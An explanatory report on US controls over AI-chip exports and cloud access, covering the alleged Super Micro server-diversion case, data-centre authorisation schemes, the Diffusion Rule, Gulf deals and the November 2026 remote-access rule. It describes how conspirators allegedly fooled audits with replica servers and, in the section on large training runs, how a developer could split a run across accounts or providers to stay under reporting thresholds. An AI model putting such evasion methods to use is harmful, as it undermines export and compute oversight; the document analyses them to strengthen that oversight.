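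Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, but the Justice Department's announcement gives a specific value for diverted servers only between late April and mid-May 2025. The department alleges that at least $510 million worth went to China in those weeks. BIS published its red flags on 13 May, near the end of that period.

Super Micro had most of the checks that BIS recommends. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which works from the indictment, describes a compliance team that noticed Company-1's growing orders, put shipments on hold and began audits. According to prosecutors, the defendants and their partners got round each check:

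| Check | How it allegedly failed | What would have been harder to fake |
|---|---|---|
| End-user papers | The defendants and Company-1 supplied false ones | Confirmation from someone outside the deal |
| Compliance holds | Liaw and Chang worked to get them lifted | A rule that sales executives cannot influence a hold |
| Proof of data-centre capacity | Company-1 had false leases | Power bills and a call to the landlord |
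| Super Micro's audit, August 2025 | Non-working replicas stood in for the servers | Switching on a random sample |
| Commerce Department inspection, December 2025 | Sun staged replicas again and lied to an officer | The same test, on machines the inspector picks |

To pass audits, the conspirators allegedly set up thousands of dummy servers where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. Before the government's visit, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto boxes and replicas. The indictment also describes a "friendly" auditor. During one audit, KEYT reports, Sun supplied photos and videos of staged servers while the auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment" at the pass-through company's expense.

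An auditor who only counts boxes and reads stickers cannot tell real servers from replicas. The auditor can turn on a working server and read the serial numbers stored in its components, which is impossible with a replica. Turning on 20 machines chosen at random would probably have exposed the alleged fraud in an hour, as long as the auditor was honest.

The size of the orders was another clue. If an eight-chip server costs about $400,000, then $2.5 billion buys about 6,250 of them, and running them all would take more than 60 megawatts before cooling. That is six times the level at which BIS now advises closer scrutiny. A buyer that keeps ordering while thousands of servers sit idle needs a very good explanation, although storing servers until a data centre opens is not suspicious in itself, since delays are common.

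### Where the case stands

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea establishes Sun's guilt and gives prosecutors a possible witness, but it does not prove the case against anyone else. The court will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

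Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). His trial was due in November but is now set for March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). The delay came after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defence. Chang has not appeared in court. The main export-control charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

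On 8 December the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced a new indictment that adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive accused of buying servers for customers that included Megaspeed, the Singapore company. He too is at large. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports the allegation that the server maker placed a compliance hold on Megaspeed in February 2025. Sun allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the compliance process, and Liaw then asked him to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company. If that is true, the hold blocked orders in Megaspeed's name, but the real buyer ordered under another name.

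Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, has said the conduct deceived the company and broke its policies. In August the company said its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme, and its independent directors have opened an investigation. Super Micro had previously been in trouble over export controls in a matter involving Iran (Gerut, 2026).

It is hard to describe Super Micro as deceived when the alleged deceivers include a co-founder who sat on its board. The company earned revenue from the sales, and US law can attribute to a company what its employees know and do at work. Prosecutors may have good reasons for charging only individuals so far, including Super Micro's cooperation, but that does not mean they found the company's controls adequate.

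### Who could have noticed?

Jensen Huang told a Senate committee in early December that Nvidia struggled to control diversion because the leak was probably at its "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). In the alleged Company-1 scheme, the supply chain was shorter. Nvidia sold to Super Micro, which sold to Company-1, which sent the servers to China. Super Micro dealt directly with Company-1, could see how fast its orders were growing and had access to its warehouses. No other company in the chain was better placed to detect the diversion. Super Micro's compliance staff apparently did see the problem, but they lacked the power to make the company act on their doubts.

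In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of deceiving server suppliers about who would use the machines. Singapore's government said that Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which then sent them to Malaysia. The charges treat the suppliers as victims and concern the lie itself, so prosecutors can bring such a case without enforcing American export law or proving that any chips reached China. This makes end-user statements more valuable, because a false one can be a crime in the buyer's own country. The local company that took the order knows the most, but it may be lying, so the server maker's best chance of detecting deception is to insist on seeing where the machines will run.

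The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* concerns four people living in the United States. Prosecutors in Florida say they bought chips through a Tampa company called Janford Realtor, which never sold any property, and that one defendant supplied chips through his own electronics business in Alabama. An order for AI chips from a property company is a very clear red flag. But checking the buyer's business doesn't help if the seller is part of the plan, and the purchase needed no export licence because it took place inside the United States. A freight company or a bank was probably the first outsider with a chance to ask questions.

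Taiwanese prosecutors have also accused insiders. In August 2026 they charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, over exports of AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). These are accusations as well, and prosecuted cases are a skewed sample because they leave out smugglers who were never caught. Still, the cases suggest that know-your-customer checks work best against strangers. When a seller's own staff are helping the buyer, the people most likely to notice are auditors, compliance officers and warehouse workers who gain nothing from the sale.

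### Paying insiders to report

The alleged Super Micro scheme required many people, including those who repacked servers into plain boxes and those who built thousands of replicas. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give people like these a reason to contact BIS. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it in April 2025, and the Senate passed it on 20 May 2026.

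As introduced, the bill would create a reward programme at BIS similar to the one the Securities and Exchange Commission runs for securities fraud. An individual who reported original information about an export violation would receive between 10% and 30% of any resulting fine the government collected, whether or not they worked for the company involved. The fines would go into a fund that pays the awards, so the programme would not need a large annual budget from Congress. The bill would also protect informants' identities and forbid employers to dismiss, demote or otherwise punish them.

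Rewards suit this trade because the evidence is often in private messages and warehouses abroad. But they depend on a fine that the government can collect, so an informant might earn nothing for reporting a shell company with no assets or a broker hiding in China, and could get rich by reporting a large American server maker. That bias may be useful, since it gives big sellers a reason to take their compliance staff seriously before one of them goes to BIS. Protection against retaliation is weaker abroad. If a local employer in Malaysia fired a warehouse worker for reporting, a US agency would struggle to get his job back, so keeping the report secret matters more for him.

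The House must pass the same text before the bill can go to the president. Shepardson and Freifeld did not list it among the chip measures in the negotiated defence bill, so it probably needs a separate House vote.

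## What must a data centre do to receive controlled chips?

A seller usually cannot monitor a server after delivery, but the firm that runs the data centre can check it every day. Since 2024 BIS has therefore offered foreign data centres easier access to chips if their operators accept continuing duties, including regular reports and visits from US officials. The US government has rewritten the terms several times, and since May 2025 it has negotiated some of the largest arrangements individually.

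### The 2024 programme for trusted data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already ran a "validated end user" programme, which let approved companies in China and India receive certain controlled goods without a new licence for each shipment. On 2 October 2024 it opened a version for data centres (Federal Register, 2024). A data centre could apply from any country where AI chips needed a licence, except those under a US arms embargo. BIS argued that this would cut paperwork, because the operator would meet strict requirements once and exporters could then ship to it under a general authorisation. It expected only about ten applications.

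The applicant must give BIS a list of its current and potential customers, unless a law forbids this, and describe any dealings with organisations on the main US restricted-party lists. It must also explain how its network is built, who supplies it, how it will keep banned equipment out, and which employees can reach the machines. Its security plan must cover guards, building access, cybersecurity that follows standards from the US agency NIST, activity logs, staff vetting and incident handling. The applicant must also state how much compute each intended use requires, which could help reviewers spot a data centre that wants far more chips than its customers need.

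Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments review the application. They also consider whether the host government has given assurances that the chips will be used safely, so they can reject a company with a clean record because of its government.

If the officials agree, BIS sends a letter that lists the permitted items and the conditions, which vary with the risk. For example, BIS might forbid access by anyone working for a company on the Entity List, or limit how much computing power the operator may provide to certain countries. Before the first shipment, the exporter must get the operator to certify how it will use the chips and that it will follow the programme's rules.

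The operator then reports every six months, by 15 July and 15 January. Each report covers the chips in the operator's inventory, when they arrived and who received them, how the operator is using its compute, and who its customers are and what they use. The operator must also let US officials review its records on site. The chips must stay at the operator's facility unless it moves them to another of its approved sites in the same country or BIS authorises a re-export.

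The six-month interval between regular reports is a weakness. If a server left the building on 2 January, the first report to show it missing would be due 194 days later. The operator must report important changes promptly, but a dishonest operator would not, and the operator also writes the inventory. The programme therefore depends heavily on on-site reviews, for which the rule sets no fixed schedule.

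BIS can revise, suspend or revoke an approval in whole or in part, even if the operator has done nothing wrong. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would remove Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese factories from the older programme at the end of the year. It said it was closing a loophole and accused neither company of a violation. A data centre that lost its approval would keep the chips it had, so the main threat is losing easy access to newer ones. That matters to an operator that wants to stay competitive, but much less to one that already has the chips it needs for a secret project.

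### The AI Diffusion Rule

The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule would have extended this bargain to most of the world. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) describes three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, would get chips almost freely. China, Russia, Iran and other embargoed countries would remain shut out. All other countries would fall into a middle tier, including Israel, Singapore and some members of NATO and the European Union, such as Poland.

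A data centre in the middle tier could get chips in four main ways. BIS set its limits in total processing performance (TPP), which the table converts into H200s at 15,832 TPP each.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit | Rough equivalent in H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception for small orders | Any company in the middle tier | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 a year |
| Ordinary licence | Buyers in the middle tier | 790 million TPP for the whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 per country |
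| National authorisation | An approved operator, separately for each country | A cap that rose every quarter | 320,000 over two years, according to the White House |
| Universal authorisation | An approved operator from the US or an ally | A share of the operator's own compute | No fixed number |

BIS would refuse ordinary licences by default once a country had used up its allocation. Chips sent under a national authorisation did not count towards that limit, so a country could get many more chips if its companies accepted the security duties. BIS set the caps on national authorisations to keep each operator about a year, or one chip generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

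The universal authorisation was for companies such as Microsoft and Google. One approval would cover their data centres in many countries, but it limited where they could put their chips. A company could place no more than 25% of its AI compute outside the United States and its 18 allies, and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. A US company also had to keep at least half of its compute in the United States.

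A US cloud provider with a million H200s would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could place up to 250,000 in the middle tier, but no more than 70,000 in any one middle-tier country, such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE), so it would need sites in at least four of those countries to use its full 250,000. A smaller American rival with 20,000 chips could put only 1,400 in the UAE, so the percentages favoured companies that were already large. Gibson Dunn found no precedent for such a location requirement in the export regulations.

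Operators with either authorisation also had to meet a long list of security standards, which BIS set out in a supplement to the regulations. They needed a record of, or a credible plan for, respecting human rights and maintaining good physical, cyber and personnel security at large data centres. They and their parent companies could not have ties to military end users. Some of the security duties would not start until 15 January 2026, as Hogan Lovells noted, which gave operators time to change their buildings and systems.

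### Why the rule fell, and what followed

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying with the rule, BIS announced that it would rescind it. It said the rule would stifle American innovation, burden companies, and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a replacement.

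The announcement came just as President Trump began a tour of the Gulf. Reuters soon reported, citing unnamed sources, a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A deal of that size would have been very hard to fit within the old rule, whose ordinary country allocation would have permitted a tenth as many chips over three years.

The promised replacement took much longer. In the meantime, according to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge the risks themselves. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's auditor whether the May press release was itself a rule, which would mean the Commerce Department should have submitted it to Congress. BIS sent a new rule for White House review on 26 February 2026 and then withdrew it, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported in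 March. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a copy of the regulations, still included the Diffusion Rule's security standards for data centres on 26 August 2026.

The November 2026 rule removed most of the Diffusion Rule and relies on a simpler distinction. In Malaysia and the four other countries it singled out for diversion risk, local operators need a licence but qualifying US-headquartered companies do not. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also restored its older licence requirements for a larger group of countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Because the rule deleted so much, an operator seeking validated status should check the current regulation before planning around the 2024 or 2025 version.

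The rule also requires exporters to obtain a licence for some chip shipments if they know that the data centre will provide Chinese customers with more than 12 million TPP, equal to about 758 H200s. A data centre that provided that much before the rule came out has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if it wants to continue.

### A real authorisation: 35,000 chips for G42

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it had authorised chip exports to two Gulf companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300s. G42 builds data centres, sells cloud services and develops AI models. It had earlier promised to remove Chinese equipment from its systems because of American concern about its ties to Chinese companies.

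Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, so G42's allowance would fill about 486 racks. These would draw around 65 megawatts before cooling, as much as a small city. Even if each chip counted for only 36,000 TPP, the score of the slightly older B200, the total would be 1.26 billion TPP, about 60% more than the Diffusion Rule's ordinary three-year allocation for the whole UAE. But an operator with a national authorisation could eventually have bought four times as much under the same rule, so the quantity alone does not make the deal more permissive than the rule.

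The conditions are harder to compare, because the Commerce Department did not publish the licences. The department said both companies had to meet rigorous security and reporting requirements and that BIS would oversee them. G42 says it will run the chips in a "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of controls it designed to satisfy the US government. In May 2025 the UAE promised to align its national security rules more closely with those of the United States and to prevent diversion. It also agreed to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it would build at home.

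G42 monitors its own site and reports to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), while the UAE government has undertaken to stop chips from being diverted. These two checks are not fully independent, because G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. BIS is the only one of the three without a stake in G42's success, though it belongs to an administration that presented the deal as a diplomatic achievement. Outsiders can't tell how often BIS inspectors may visit or what would happen after a breach.

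Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s to the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more, as GB300s. An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, so the newer licences allow a total TPP of roughly 300 million, less than a quarter of G42's allowance. Microsoft works with G42 in the UAE under an assurance agreement that the US and UAE governments helped to shape. If Microsoft broke its conditions, US prosecutors could reach its executives and most of its assets, so it has more to lose than a company based in Abu Dhabi. This is probably the best argument for the nationality test in the November 2026 rule, although an American headquarters is little evidence of how well a company guards a particular building.

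### Landlord, server owner and cloud provider

Several companies often share the work of building and running a data centre. In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt project in Abu Dhabi that G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. Elsewhere, a property company may provide the building and power, a leasing company may own the servers, and a cloud provider may rent them out.

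| | Landlord | Server owner | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Doors, cameras, power and cooling | The right to move, sell or repossess the servers | Software and customer accounts |
| Duties that suit it | Guard the site, log every machine that leaves, admit inspectors | Keep the inventory and report a sale or move | Report customers and usage, cut off access |
| What it may not know | Which chips are in the racks and who uses them | Who is logged in | Who has physical access, or who is about to buy the servers |

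The 2024 programme fits a company that does all three jobs. An approved data centre may use its chips only at its "own facility". The older programme for China and India also allows a facility over which the user can show effective control, but BIS omitted that option from the data-centre programme. A cloud provider that rents space in someone else's building may therefore struggle to qualify. The Diffusion Rule focused on ownership of the chips instead. A US Census Bureau bulletin, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), describes the universal authorisation as one for data centres that "own their advanced computing capacity". A landlord that owned no chips would not have needed this authorisation, even though it might provide the building's security.

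Suppose a leasing company owns 500 H200s in a rented building in Johor and leases them to a cloud provider. The leasing company made the promises to BIS, including one to report who uses the chips, but only the cloud provider knows who the users are. If the cloud provider stops paying, the leasing company might repossess the servers and sell them to another Malaysian company. That sale would be an in-country transfer, which now generally needs a licence. The landlord's staff would see the servers going onto a truck, but they may have no reason to ask whether the transfer is licensed unless the contract or the chips' export licence requires it.

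The November 2026 rule creates a similar problem even when the chips stay where they are. Morrison Foerster explain that it covers a later change of use, even if the company holding the chips took no part in the original sale. It also adds together data centres networked to work as one. If the cloud provider rented all 500 chips in Johor to Chinese customers, their combined TPP would be about 7.9 million, below the 12 million limit. If it did the same with another 500 at a linked site in Indonesia, the total would be 15.8 million. The cloud provider would know it had crossed the limit, but the two landlords and the leasing company might not.

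BIS could remedy this by naming all three companies in the licence and giving each the duties it can carry out. For example, the landlord could confirm every removal directly to BIS, so that the owner's inventory is not the only record. Tang and Tran (2026) report in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that a working group of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, thought it "quite doable" to make screened users, approved locations and audits conditions of exports to overseas data centres. That seems right for a site with one operator, but when three companies are involved it also depends on contracts that let information and inspectors pass between them, even if they are competitors.

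### What operators and host governments object to

Cloud providers dislike giving a foreign government their customer lists. A bank in Riyadh may not want US officials to know how much compute it rents, and a local privacy law may forbid the disclosure. Under the 2024 rule, an applicant need not list its customers where local law prevents it. This avoids a conflict between the two countries' laws but leaves reviewers with less information to check.

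Operators have a stronger complaint that the rules change too often. A large data centre can take two years to build, and the US government changed course more than once between January 2025 and November 2026. A company that redesigned its building to meet the January 2025 standards might have wasted its money. BIS can reply that it needs room to respond to rapid changes in AI, but it could still guarantee each approval for a fixed number of years unless the operator broke its terms.

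Host governments objected most to the tiers and caps. On the day BIS announced the Diffusion Rule, two European commissioners said they were concerned that it restricted some EU members and not others. Nvidia and Oracle warned that the rule would push customers towards Chinese suppliers. Microsoft wanted the government to drop the caps on middle-tier countries but keep the security standards for data centres, which suggests that at least some large operators would accept inspections and reports if they were sure of getting enough chips. The November 2026 rule has revived the debate in South-East Asia. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reports that Singapore is reviewing the rule.

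Some governments may also see American inspections as a way to spy on them. Tang and Tran warn that stricter conditions can raise a country's counterintelligence concerns and encourage it to build computing capacity that no foreign power controls. Each new monitoring requirement could then shorten the time the United States has any influence. Huawei's small output limits this risk for now, but if Chinese suppliers catch up, host countries would probably first drop the conditions they had accepted reluctantly.

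Critics in Washington worry that the Gulf deals require too little. They cite G42's past links with China and the unpublished terms, and some object to combining security conditions with investment promises. A government that has spent billions on American data centres may expect leniency if one of its companies breaks a rule. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, answered in May 2025 that diversion from large sites is easy to detect, because the racks are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, and someone can go and count them. His argument is reasonable for theft, since a rack of 72 liquid-cooled chips is much harder to smuggle out or replace with a convincing dummy than a single boxed server. But finding all 486 racks in place would not show an inspector who is using them over the network.

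## What must cloud providers know about the customers who rent AI chips?

A company in Beijing can rent a server in Malaysia and train a model on it remotely. Until November 2026 this usually required no US licence. BIS now requires one when an overseas data centre provides Chinese companies with a large amount of computing power, so cloud providers have to find out who owns their customers and how much computing power each one uses. Governments and researchers have proposed broader schemes for identifying customers, but none is in force in the United States.

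### Why export rules missed rented chips

The export rules did not cover rented chips, because the customer never receives the chip. Someone who rents an H200 in Johor only uploads data and downloads the results.

BIS reasoned the same way about software. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS held that a company hosting software on an American server did not export it to the foreigners who used it there, provided they could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. The 2009 opinion that exempted cloud computing was therefore part of a general theory of what counts as an export.

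That theory mattered little when few people could rent anything like a supercomputer. By 2023 a customer could rent thousands of AI chips by the hour, including chips that BIS would not let it buy. BIS asked for public comments on the problem in October 2023. In May 2025 it warned that, as an exception, a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a cloud provider would use the chips to train models for Chinese companies for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The controls still did not cover ordinary commercial models.

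Malaysia became an important source of this rented computing power. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal investigation of giant data centres there that serve China's leading AI companies. He argues that the US government largely chose this system and had good reasons. Renting has an advantage for Washington because a provider can cut off a tenant more easily than anyone can take back a sold chip. However, the tenant keeps any model it has already trained.

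### A scheme borrowed from banking

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's 2023 paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposes a scheme based on the know-your-customer rules that banks follow. Heim's later work on the four roles of cloud providers develops the same approach.

Under their scheme, the government and industry would agree on a compute threshold high enough to exclude ordinary customers. For customers above the threshold, providers would verify identities, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. The threshold would change as the technology changed. The US government would need enough expert staff to run the scheme, and it would have to persuade other countries to adopt something similar, since customers could otherwise rent chips abroad.

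Egan and Heim argued that controls on digital access can be more precise than controls on chip sales. A cloud provider can let a customer rent 500 chips but not 50,000, and change the limit at any time.

Banking also shows the limits of customer checks, because shell companies have been getting past them for decades. A Singapore company with real directors and a real bank account will pass a basic identity check even if its money and instructions come from Shenzhen. To detect this, the provider has to trace who owns the company, which takes longer and often depends on documents the customer supplies.

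### The January 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department turned part of this idea into a draft regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required US providers of "infrastructure as a service" to verify the identity of every foreign customer and make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. Infrastructure as a service means basic processing, storage or networking that customers rent over the internet.

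A provider would have collected the customer's name, address, contact details, means of payment and internet addresses. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have looked for anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it. If the provider learned that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks, it would have had 15 days to report the customer, the expected number of operations and the dates of the training run.

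President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had set a provisional definition of such a model. Training had to take more than 10²⁶ operations, on a single-site cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At 16-bit precision, that speed requires about 100,000 H100s. A customer could therefore have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model that fell outside the definition, by running a third as many chips for about three times as long.

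The identity checks were much broader. They came from an older order, which President Trump signed in January 2021 in response to foreign hackers who rented American servers. They had no compute threshold, so someone abroad who rented a small web server for $5 a month would have had to prove their identity. American customers would have been affected too, because a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking everyone.

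The Commerce Department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the training reports. Trump's 2021 order still provides a basis for identity checks. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have imposed a related duty on operators of computing clusters, but the governor vetoed it.

### How a large training run can look small

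The 10²⁶ threshold is easier to judge in terms of chips and days:

chip-days = total operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 86,400)

An H200 has a peak speed of 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip sustains during training, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a large run. At that rate, the chip performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations in a day (86,400 seconds), so the run takes about 2.9 million chip-days. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour per chip, it would cost about $175 million.

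| H200s in use | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days |
| 30,000 | 97 days |
| 10,000 | 292 days |
| 758 | 10.6 years |

A provider would notice a customer who rented 30,000 chips for 97 days, but the customer could divide the work in several ways. It could open three accounts with one provider and rent 10,000 chips through each, so that each account performed about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, well under the threshold. This is the easiest method to detect, because the provider can see that machines in supposedly separate accounts are constantly exchanging data.

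The customer could instead rent 10,000 chips from each of three providers at the same time. No provider would see the whole training run. However, slow connections between the sites would make training less efficient, and each provider might notice unusually heavy outbound traffic.

Using several providers in turn is probably the best option for a developer trying to hide a large training run. Developers regularly save a partly trained model to a file in case a machine fails. A developer could train on 30,000 chips at one provider for about 24 days, then move the file to another provider and continue there. Four providers would each record 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the developer would lose little more than the time needed for three moves.

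A government agency could add the pieces together if every provider reported to it, but providers would have to report smaller jobs. With a reporting threshold of 10²⁵, they would report all four parts of this run, though possibly under four company names, so the agency would also need to know who owned each company. It would also receive many more reports about harmless work.

### Two bills with different purposes

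The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The bill would add remote access to that list, so BIS could require a licence for the use of a chip even if nobody had moved or sold it. It would not itself impose a licence requirement. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. In November, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) expected it or similar legislation to move forward.

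The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced on 26 June 2026, would let US cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. A provider that suspects a customer of working for a foreign adversary may be unsure whether it can legally tell the government. Existing law restricts disclosure of customers' content and records, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). This law is probably the Stored Communications Act of 1986.

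Moolenaar said the bill would require providers to verify their users' identities, but the bill as IANS describes it only allows them to report customers. A provider that reports a large customer may lose that customer's revenue. Banks face a similar conflict of interest, which is why the law requires them to report suspicious transactions. A voluntary scheme would mostly help companies that already want to cooperate.

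### What the November 2026 rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is the first US rule to limit large-scale commercial renting of AI chips. It does this by controlling the chips' supply. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer covered chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives certain customers access to a "significant volume" of computing power.

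This part of the rule concerns customers that already need a licence to buy the chips, chiefly companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or Macau. The location of the data centre does not matter, so a data centre in Norway that serves a Chinese company can fall under the rule. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) wrongly describes this part as a restriction on data centres in embargoed countries.

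Morrison Foerster explain that the rule covers the AI chips in entry 3A090, computers that contain them, and related software and technology. It leaves out high-bandwidth memory sold separately. A foreign server maker that builds a small number of covered American chips into a larger machine is still subject to the rule, because the usual exemption for foreign products with little US content does not apply.

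The threshold for a significant volume is 12 million TPP, or about 758 H200s, regardless of the data centre's total size. A provider with 100,000 chips therefore needs this licence to rent 900 H200s to Chinese companies, but not to rent 700.

BIS promises to review licence applications case by case, which is more favourable than its presumption of denial for sales of the fastest chips to China. The seller must apply if it knows about the Chinese use before shipping. If the use begins later, the data centre's owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer must apply.

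This later duty relies on treating a change of customers as an in-country transfer, even though no chip moves. Morrison Foerster call some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments "contestable". The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a firmer legal basis by explicitly authorising it to control remote access.

### What a provider has to check

BIS requires "robust due diligence", including checks on whether people in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control the customer. Suppose a cloud provider in Johor rents 400 H200s to the Singapore subsidiary of a company in Hangzhou, and 300 to a company in Macau. Together the chips have about 11.1 million TPP, just below the limit. A Malaysian reseller then rents 200 chips and sublets 100 of them to a company in Shenzhen. The total rises to about 12.7 million, so the provider now has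 to consider whether it needs a licence.

The provider would not learn this from the reseller's name and address. Since the rule covers indirect access, the provider has to ask the reseller who its customers are, find out where their parent companies are headquartered, and keep a running total. It should also repeat the checks, because a Chinese company might later buy one of the customers.

BIS should be clearer about whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to several customers combined. Its summary of the licence requirement refers to access for "an entity" in one sentence and for "companies" in the next. If the limit applied to each customer separately, none of the three in this example would come close to it, but a cautious provider will count them together.

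Because the limit applies to the combined total, a hundred Chinese companies that each rent one eight-chip server would also exceed it. So a provider cannot check the ownership of only its big customers, even though the rule targets large volumes of compute.

A Singapore company does not count as Chinese just because Chinese citizens founded it or work there, so the provider needs the company's corporate records more than the passports of its founders and employees.

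### Recommendation systems and other exemptions

The remote-access licence does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for an online shop or videos for a social media feed. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business, but it depends on how the customer uses the chips, and the same company may have both exempt and other uses. ByteDance, for example, runs recommendation systems and also trains large language models.

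Usage data alone may not show which kind of model the customer is training. The provider could ask the customer to sign a statement and put the exempt work on separate machines, but a dishonest customer could still use those machines to train a language model. This exemption will probably be the hardest part of the rule to police.

US-headquartered companies are exempt from the new licence requirement in Malaysia and four other countries if they submit reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. The exemption does not cover remote access. Microsoft, for example, could receive chips in Johor without the country licence but would still need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP of them to Chinese companies.

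Data centres inside the United States appear to fall outside the remote-access limit. A chip that stays in Virginia has not been exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so there is no transaction for the rule to license. This is a strange result for a rule about Chinese use of American computing power, though the US government can still search a data centre in Virginia and order its operator to hand over records.

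### Dates, penalties and comments

Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect on 19 November 2026 can qualify for a grace period. It runs until 21 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *SemiAnalysis* (2026). A data centre that was already over the limit and misses the February 2027 licence deadline will "face future export restrictions".

A company that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips has to take that threat seriously, because it could lose its supply. One that already has enough chips and few assets in the United States might take the risk. BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions and new licence requirements on countries whose governments tolerate evasion, and to lower their status in the export-control system. The agency may be hoping that Malaysia will police its own data centres to protect the rest of its trade with the US.

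BIS used the 2018 export-control law to issue the rule without asking for comments first. Morrison Foerster advises companies commenting before the 19 January 2027 deadline to address the 12 million limit and the method of adding up linked sites. A small change in the wording of either could affect more customers than one elsewhere in the rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen that happen with a BIS rule. BIS staff will still have to interpret the rule and decide on licences.

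### Does 12 million TPP stop a serious developer?

The limit would make a run of 10²⁶ operations impractical. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, 12 million TPP delivers about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the run would take more than ten years. Using newer chips would not shorten it, because fewer of the faster chips would fit under the limit. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve the time.

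The rule still leaves room for a capable developer to do useful work on smaller models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that the full training of its V3 model in 2024 took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H200s. A customer with 758 H200s could supply that many hours in about five months. Developing such a model would take longer, because the figure excludes the experiments before the final run.

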